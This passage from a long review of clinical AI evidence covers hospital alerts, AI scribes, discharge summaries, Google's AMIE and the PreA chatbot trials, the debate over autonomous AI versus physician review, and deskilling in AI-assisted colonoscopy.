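Mortality is 13.3% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.5% among the rest. This difference of 4.2 percentage points is larger than the one in the TREWS study, even though the alert has no effect. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove the difference, because it comes from staffing.

Prompt confirmation could also seem less useful than it is, because clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. The TREWS researchers adjusted for severity, which should reduce this bias, but the records may not have captured everything the clinicians saw.

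*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a Korean study, has the same weakness in a more severe form. It followed 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert from the model. The researchers counted the 1,409 whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours as the AI-guided group, and the rest as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, could count as usual care, which would make responding to alerts look protective even if it achieved nothing.

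### Fairer comparisons

Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing patients according to whether the alert was switched on, regardless of how clinicians responded. Trials that did so have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of nursing-related research, describes two of them. In a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, sepsis monitoring led to shorter stays and lower mortality. Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes in theirs.

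In a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner when staff had an AI's alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% received them within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care, a difference of about one patient in 12.

If a hospital already uses a warning, researchers can compare patients who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only one triggers alerts. According to the nursing review, Gallo and colleagues used this method to evaluate a deterioration alert and estimated that fewer patients just above the threshold needed their care escalated than those just below it. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, so the sickest patients may benefit more or less.

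Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. In a study by Verma and colleagues, also included in the nursing review, mortality fell after a hospital introduced a warning system. Once the researchers accounted for changes among patients not exposed to the system, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that it had no effect.

A South Korean trial may provide better evidence on cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for this stepped-wedge trial at several hospitals. Every group of patients eventually gets the alerts, but each group's start date is chosen at random. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company that develops medical AI.

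### What the helpful warnings had in common

Warnings seem most useful when the clinician can do something about the problem. A cardiologist can open a blocked artery, and a scan was the obvious next step after a positive result in EAGLE. The Taiwanese mortality trial is an exception, since its alert didn't specify a disease or a treatment. Perhaps intensive care helped because staff could find and treat several different problems.

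Warnings also have to come early enough for clinicians to act. The second Epic model typically gave at least an hour's warning before clinicians recognised sepsis, whereas many of the first model's alerts may have come when clinicians already suspected it.

Making a particular person responsible for responding to an alert probably helps. The Taiwanese alerts went directly to the patient's physician or the cardiologist on duty, and EAGLE's reminders made the email harder to ignore. When an alert appears on the screens of everyone caring for a patient, each of them may assume that somebody else will deal with it.

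False alarms matter most when they are frequent or take a lot of work to check. A heart attack alert that wakes a cardiologist and prepares an operating team has to be right most of the time. The mortality alert could be wrong more often, because it flagged only about one patient in 11 and physicians could begin by looking at the patient again. That second look was rarely a waste of time, since 23% of the patients it identified died within 90 days when physicians received no alert.

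These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in too many ways to show which features mattered. A hospital could test one explanation by randomly assigning patients to have the same alerts sent either to the ward doctor or to a dedicated response team.

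## When the AI does the work and the clinician reviews it

A hospital alert leaves the doctor to find out what is wrong and decide what to do. Other systems do some of the work, such as drafting a visit note or discharge letter or interviewing the patient, and a clinician checks it. This can save a lot of time, but the clinician has to notice what the AI got wrong.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that it covered 72,000 patient visits and that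 physicians with Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than those without a scribe, which is about 12 minutes a day for a physician who spends two hours a day on notes. Both scribes may also have reduced burnout.

A stepped-wedge trial found a larger time saving. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, and clinicians felt less exhausted and less detached from other people. Their sense of professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

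Results also depend on the product. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), physicians used two scribes in random order. One saved more time and physicians liked it more, although burnout fell with both. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes an observational study in which clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. They may have used it more because it suited them, so pressing everyone to use it that often might not save as much.

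The results on burnout are encouraging, but clinicians rated their own burnout and knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement could come from the novelty of the tool or from relief that their employer was doing something about paperwork.

There is less evidence about errors. In the stepped-wedge trial, note quality did not fall and the diagnosis codes used for billing became more accurate. But an average quality score can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. Leaving a drug allergy out of one note in 500, for example, would barely lower the average. Researchers need to count such errors directly, and *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) proposes a way to do so for AI summaries. Pimenta works for Tortus, which makes AI for clinicians.

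### What reviewing a draft demands

A draft can contain a false statement or leave out a true one. A clinician can catch a false statement by comparing each sentence with what the patient said, but this check doesn't reveal omissions. If the note leaves out the patient's chest pain, the clinician has to remember it to notice that it's missing, and a fluent note that looks complete gives them no reason to search for it.

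Clinicians can check an AI's draft most easily when they witnessed the events it describes. When doctors review an AI scribe's note, they have just had the conversation it records. But a doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary may have met the patient only that morning, after a two-week stay under other teams. Checking that summary requires going back through the record, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

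Careful review can easily use up the time saved. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, a saving of 22 minutes a day is just over a minute per patient, and that already accounts for whatever checking the clinicians in the trial chose to do. Another minute on each note would have used up almost all of it. When hospitals introduce scribes so that clinicians can see more patients, the clinicians have a reason to skim the notes.

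Sam Ashoo, a US physician, doubts that doctors can still reliably check AI's work. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), he cites a growing body of research in which physicians often missed errors in medical information from AI. US medical boards nevertheless hold the physician responsible for any harm.

### Discharge summaries in London

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. Two London trusts (Chelsea and Westminster, and Central and North West London) use an NHS tool that drafts these summaries from the medical record, according to EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool*. The tool is meant to get patients home sooner and free up beds. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors fear the summaries will leave out clinically important information.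 Omissions are the errors that a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss.

The London evidence comes from pilots and expert evaluation, not a randomised trial. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), researchers at Imperial College Healthcare developed an LLM system inside a secure data environment and had experts assess its summaries. Expert evaluation is a sensible first step because it can reveal common faults before any patient is affected. But experts looking for faults read summaries differently from a junior doctor with several patients waiting to go home.

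A randomised trial could assign patients to an AI-drafted or a doctor-written summary and count the errors in the signed versions. Doctors forget things too, so the AI's drafts only need to be at least as good, after review, as the summaries doctors write now.

### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its replies had become slow.

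Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It chose each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It then gave patients a summary of their account to correct and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept for later comparison and did not show to the patient or the doctor.

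One of seven specially trained physicians watched every chat live through a shared screen. They had instructions to stop it if any of four things happened:

- the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others
- the conversation with the AI caused significant distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

No supervisor had to step in under these rules in 100 completed chats, but supervisors commented in three: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The study later appeared in *The Lancet*, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

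Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (about 75%) and at the top in 55 (56%).

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who had seen the patients, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE could not see patients' records or examine them, so it was reasonable for AMIE to keep more diagnoses open and suggest more tests.

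The raters were imperfectly blinded to which answers were AMIE's. They made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

### What a study without a control group cannot show

The AMIE study was designed to show whether the arrangement was workable and safe enough to test further, and it did. But every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows whether it made the appointments shorter or longer, or the doctors' diagnoses better or worse.

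Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. Some compared it to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking information instead of collecting it. These impressions are useful, but they don't show whether the changes improved care. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is appropriately hedged, because the study had no comparison group and so cannot establish an improvement.

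The comparison with doctors has a similar problem. The doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own, and in at least 44 cases they had looked at its transcript or summary. The study had no group of doctors working alone, so it compared AMIE alone with doctors who had the patient's record, an examination and, often, AMIE's help.

AMIE's list may also have influenced the final diagnoses used to score it. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis often rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have read the list. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not significant and its accuracy was high in both groups.

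Zero stops in 100 chats is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, there would have been roughly 50 stops if AMIE had interviewed the patients in all 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study. The patients who took part were also probably safer to interview than most, because the study excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints and those who needed emergency care, and required a laptop or desktop computer. No participant needed emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognise a real emergency remains untested.

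### Letting the physician sign off later

Live supervision requires a physician for the whole of every chat, so it cannot relieve a shortage of doctors. To save physicians' time, the AI can instead collect the history and send its suggestions to a physician, who approves or changes them later. Until then, the AI gives the patient no individual medical advice.

Brodeur and colleagues report that, in simulated consultations run by Google, this version of AMIE prepared better histories, diagnoses and plans for the supervising physician than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did. They also describe Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan that is already in use. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so patients get an answer immediately and a correction soon afterwards if they need one. With delayed sign-off, patients wait longer but receive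 no unchecked advice.

Waiting for a physician's review is acceptable for a rash but not for chest pain, so the AI would have to recognise urgent cases by itself. The physician also depends on the AI to ask the right questions. If the AI never asked a patient with back pain about numbness, the transcript may still look thorough, and the physician may approve the plan. Similarly, in the Nigerian experiment by Abaluck and colleagues, reviewers who read notes saw much more improvement than did physicians who had examined the patients.

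Physicians could concentrate on the AI's doubtful cases if they could tell which ones those were. AMIE's confidence would not have helped them tell, because it was not associated with accuracy and rose during each conversation whether or not the final list of diagnoses was right. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving doctors AMIE's written reasoning would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

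### A randomised trial of a chatbot before the consultation

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why a comparison group is useful. It reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The analysis covered 2,069 patients at two busy hospitals in western China, who were randomly assigned to use PreA alone before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

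| Average result | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.5 minutes | None |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Consultation | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Value of the report, rated by specialists out of 5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). After allowing for the extra reading, each specialist saved about 65 seconds per patient. Staff help made no significant difference, so patients could use the chatbot on their own.

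The reports for patients who did not use PreA contained only their age and sex, so the large gap in the value of the reports is less impressive than it looks. Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but that comparison was not randomised.

Tao and colleagues compared specialists' notes for patients with and without PreA to see whether the specialists were copying the AI. They found no detectable difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that the specialists kept using their own judgement. The lack of a difference is equally a reason to doubt that PreA improved their decisions, since better decisions should have changed the notes. Fifteen seconds is too short to verify a report of that kind, and in practice the specialists checked PreA's work by talking to the patient.

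The trial's main outcomes were time and people's ratings of the experience. These measures do not show whether patients got healthier or whether a three-minute consultation missed more than a four-minute one. The time saved may still be worthwhile for hospitals with long queues, provided patients do no worse.

A further trial in China could show whether the AI should do more than take the patient's history. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a registered plan to compare usual intake with two kinds of AI help, one of which also drafts a complete note with a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers will measure time saved and check whether the AI distorts physicians' decisions.

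Google has also begun a larger test of its own system with Included Health, a US provider of online care. The study will compare the AI with standard practice among patients recruited across the country. It was awaiting ethics approval when Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. By August it was under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Google has not yet reported results.

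### The case for AI without physician review

These systems all keep a physician in charge. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in *JAMA* that this will soon make care worse. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that LLMs already match or outperform physicians at all five.

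They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together, so physicians who review its work to correct errors will tend to make it worse. This happens when reviewers overrule more right answers than wrong ones, as the physicians in the CORA study did.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill. The forecast in the title of a later opinion article, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), is easier to defend because it covers only some tasks.

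The argument comes during a political dispute. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The same week, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care.

### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) says that AI should support physicians and calls it "augmented intelligence" to emphasize this. In August 2026 it published a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded directly to the *JAMA* article. According to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *WIRED*, his main objections were that some of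 the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradicted the article's conclusion. He also cited research from February 2026 in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

Whyte is right that much of the argument relies on simulations. But the same objection applies to the AMA's own position, because there is also little good evidence that physician review makes a strong AI safer in real care. The research on patients and chatbots is relevant to people who look for advice by themselves, but less relevant to a system like AMIE, which leads the interview.

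Examination and context are a stronger reason to keep physicians involved. A doctor can feel an abdomen, notice that a patient is frightened, or know that the nearest scanner is three hours away. The AMIE study provides some evidence of this advantage, since its doctors' plans were more practical and cheaper than the AI's. But physicians have this advantage only if they see the patient, because a physician who just reads a transcript knows little that the AI does not.

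The AMA also has a report on accountability, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*. Patients need someone to answer for a mistake, but who is responsible is a separate question from who is more accurate. If a physician signs 200 plans a day with no time to read them, the signature identifies someone to blame without making the plans any safer. The law could also make a company or hospital answer for an AI's mistakes.

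Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in medicine, accepts more of the case for AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem. But he argues that Emanuel and his co-authors underrate what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and how likely patients are to go on valuing it. A patient may want a doctor to explain a cancer diagnosis without believing that the doctor is more accurate than the AI. That preference is a good reason to offer a doctor's time, but not to have a doctor approve every prescription for an uncomplicated infection.

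In the AMIE study, patients' attitudes to AI improved after one conversation with it, and most would be happy to use it again. But fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

### When review adds accuracy and when it subtracts

Whether review helps depends on the reviewer and on how often the AI is wrong. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 AI plans. In this example, a reviewer who reads only the AI's plan corrects 40% of the wrong plans and wrongly changes 4% of the right ones. A reviewer who also examines the patient corrects 80% of the wrong plans and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones.

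| AI's error rate | Reviewer | Plans corrected | Plans spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reads the plan | 80 | 32 | 48 better |
| 10% | Reads the plan | 40 | 36 | 4 better |
| 5% | Reads the plan | 20 | 38 | 18 worse |
| 5% | Also examines the patient | 40 | 19 | 21 better |

The reviewer who reads the plan is equally skilled in the first three rows. Review becomes harmful in the third because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Emanuel and his co-authors are therefore right that reviewing everything can stop making sense as models improve. However, the last row shows that a physician with new information can still improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time.

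Review can also help if physicians focus on the doubtful cases. Suppose some signal picks out 100 plans that contain 30 of the 50 mistakes. A physician who reads only those plans would correct 12 mistakes and introduce mistakes into about three of the correct plans. AMIE's confidence could not serve as that signal, but disagreement between two different models might.

Counting every error equally can also be misleading. If the 20 plans that reviewers corrected would each have endangered a patient, and the 38 they made worse each gained only an unnecessary blood test, the review was worthwhile. This supports giving reviewers narrow instructions like those for AMIE's supervisors, who intervened only to prevent danger.

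Clinicians reviewing an AI's work can also build on its suggestions instead of overruling them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 *Nature* paper on AMIE, cites research in which general cardiologists handled difficult specialist cases with AMIE's help. The quality of their management improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. AMIE suggested possibilities they might have missed, and they ruled out the ones that did not fit. This is good evidence that AMIE helped the cardiologists, but it does not show that they did better than AMIE alone.

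### What has been measured in real care

The five tasks in the *JAMA* article have had very different amounts of testing. The table shows the evidence from AMIE and PreA.

| Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information from patients | Real clinics | Physicians rated most of AMIE's interviews favourably; PreA shortened consultations |
| Listing diagnoses | Real clinic | AMIE not significantly different from doctors who could read its list |
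| Choosing tests | Real clinics | AMIE's overall plans less practical and less cost-effective; PreA's tests matched 71% of specialists' notes |
| Choosing treatment | Real clinic | AMIE's plans similarly appropriate and safe, but nobody acted on them |
| Managing disease over several visits | Simulated patients | AMIE at least as good as 21 primary care doctors, within the trial's margin |

The evidence for having AI do the work is strongest for interviewing patients. For the other tasks, neither AMIE nor PreA treated real patients without a physician, so these studies cannot show whether autonomous care would be better or worse. The case for AI alone is strongest for tasks where everything relevant can be written down, such as checking a prescription against a guideline, and weakest where the decision depends on an examination or on what the patient is willing to do.

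Newer models strengthen the case for this arrangement, but less so for tasks that need a physical exam, because better reasoning can't show an AI how a patient's abdomen feels. AMIE ran on models from 2025 and PreA on a small one from 2024, so today's systems would probably reason better. In the April 2026 NOHARM study, leading LLMs working alone still outscored physicians who had access to a much newer model. Access to the patient's record might fix some of AMIE's impractical suggestions. Google has since tested a version that can see and hear patients by video, although only with actors.

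Better models also make the reviewer's work harder. A clinician who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to keep reading closely. If only one draft in 200 contains a serious mistake, a clinician who reviews 20 a day will get one such draft about every two weeks, and may well have stopped reading closely by then.

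## What regular use of AI does to clinicians' skill

A clinician who has been skimming an AI's drafts can go back to reading them closely, but that helps only if they can still recognise a mistake. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular work with AI, would make close reading less effective. Emanuel and his co-authors cite deskilling in arguing for AI alone, but so far there is little evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, of colonoscopy.

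### Lost skills, missing skills and bad habits

Experienced clinicians can lose a skill because they practise it less, or because they search less carefully when they expect the AI to point things out. The loss shows only when they work without the AI and do worse than they used to.

Trainees who have always had AI may never acquire the skill. This is harder to detect than skill loss because there is no earlier level to compare them with. Their results with AI can look good, and their unaided results may improve every year yet still lag behind those of trainees who learned without it. Researchers therefore need to compare them with trainees at the same stage who learned without AI. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

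Clinicians can also learn bad habits from AI. If an AI is good at finding small raised growths and poor at finding flat ones, a clinician who works with it every day may come to look mainly for the raised ones. Their overall score could stay the same or rise. To detect the problem, researchers would have to check which growths the clinician misses without AI, and whether the AI tends to miss the same ones.

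### AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the endoscopist can usually remove on the spot. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The AI can mark only what is on the screen, so it cannot help find a polyp behind a fold if the endoscopist never points the camera there.

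The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis with more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. But many of the additional adenomas were tiny, and detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. Endoscopists using AI also removed more harmless polyps.

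The gain can persist in routine care. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study in which randomly selected US veterans' hospitals received AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it.

No randomised trial has shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA, 2025) estimated that using it for 10,000 people would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths but lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies. It made no recommendation for or against. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), a panel's paper in the *BMJ*, weakly advised against routine use, while the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy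 (ESGE) weakly supported it. The groups disagree mostly about whether a small, uncertain benefit is worth the extra procedures.

HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the "AI era", compared with 0.21% before it. But the researchers compared patients from 2022–2025 with patients from 2015–2019, whether or not their doctors had used AI, so any other change between those periods could explain the difference. The recorded adenoma detection rate was also under 4% in both periods, which suggests that the records missed most adenomas.

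### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

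The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable and the AI was responsible for the fall, endoscopists missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

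The rate fell at all four centres. However, the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed adenomas were probably mostly the less dangerous kind. Advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm this.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost the same (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason.

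Workload may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried endoscopists would find fewer adenomas, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. But the rise is partly due to Poland suspending its bowel screening programme in January 2022, after which the centres filled the free appointments with patients from their waiting lists. The count leaves out screening colonoscopies, so total workload may have risen much less. The bigger worry is that the waiting-list patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

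The results of colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, and the same gain would have brought the rate at these centres to about 34%. Either regular use of AI made endoscopists worse even when they were using it, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

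Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest from these figures that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in the comparison group have been using it on other days and have become worse without it. This could be true of some trials, but it cannot explain the result at the US veterans' hospitals, where the control sites did not have the AI and the sites that received it improved on their own earlier results.

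The fall was also quick. The endoscopists averaged only about 40 colonoscopies with AI in the period analysed, after careers averaging nearly 28 years. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, so if the effect is real, a lapse in attention is a more plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A lapse in attention might be quick to reverse.

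### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
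|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a fall of up to about five points. The inexperienced group spent well over a year in the study, and ordinary practice should have improved their skills in that time. That improvement could have hidden a harmful effect of AI.

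The Norwegian endoscopists stopped using the AI completely before the final period, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after endoscopists stop using the AI completely.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the Polish arrangement. It covers three years at a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved at unaided detection, while those with low rates stayed about the same. This is reassuring, but gains from three years of experience could have hidden a harmful effect of AI. The research team also included developers of the AI, according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

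A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), also raises a concern about bad habits. Endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers per colonoscopy without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes around polyps draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. However, patients were not randomly assigned to AI, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook a cancer because of a box around a tiny polyp. In the randomised trials, detection of advanced growths rose slightly with AI.

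### Evidence that AI improves unaided skill

Trainees might also learn from AI, because a box around a polyp they had overlooked shows them what to look for next time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained endoscopists also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had got them used to inspecting the bowel more slowly.

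This result is less firm than the 6,000 colonoscopies suggest. Detection rates vary widely between endoscopists, and with three people in each group, one talented trainee could produce most of the difference. Better evidence is lacking. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helped while it was on, and identifies AI's effect on later unaided work as the priority for research.

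### Why a single session misses these effects

Most experiments with AI last an hour or two, which is too short for habits to change. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They define four effects that researchers should estimate separately. The table shows invented results for a simple trial that would do this. Researchers would randomly assign endoscopists to the four groups.

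| Group | Months 1–9 | Months 10–12 | Detection in months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No AI | No AI | 28% |
| Late start | No AI | AI | 36% |
| Always | AI | AI | 33% |
| Early stop | AI | No AI | 25% |

- The immediate effect is what AI does for someone who has just received it (late start minus never, +8 points).
- The habituation effect is what changes as people get used to having it (always minus late start, −3 points).
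- The global effect is the total effect of adopting AI (always minus never, +5 points).
- The skilling effect is what earlier use does to unaided work (early stop minus never, −3 points). A negative value indicates deskilling and a positive one indicates that AI has taught people something.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A single-session experiment measures only the immediate effect, so here it would overstate the benefit of adopting AI. A trial that switched AI on and off for the same endoscopists could also overstate it. If part-time use changed their habits as much as full-time use, the trial would compare 33% with 25% and also show a gain of 8 points.

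The full design, which Wang and Baiocchi call a stepped double wedge, staggers when AI use starts and stops so that researchers can see how each effect develops. It also includes a group that never uses AI, which the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies lacked. With this group, researchers can separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning and from changes in patients.

The drawback is that such a study would need to be large. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 28% to 25% takes about 3,400 colonoscopies in each of the two groups compared. If an endoscopist does 100 in three months, each group would need 34 endoscopists, even before allowing for differences between them. Researchers would also need to follow the early-stop group for longer to learn whether its skill returned.

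### Proposals for training

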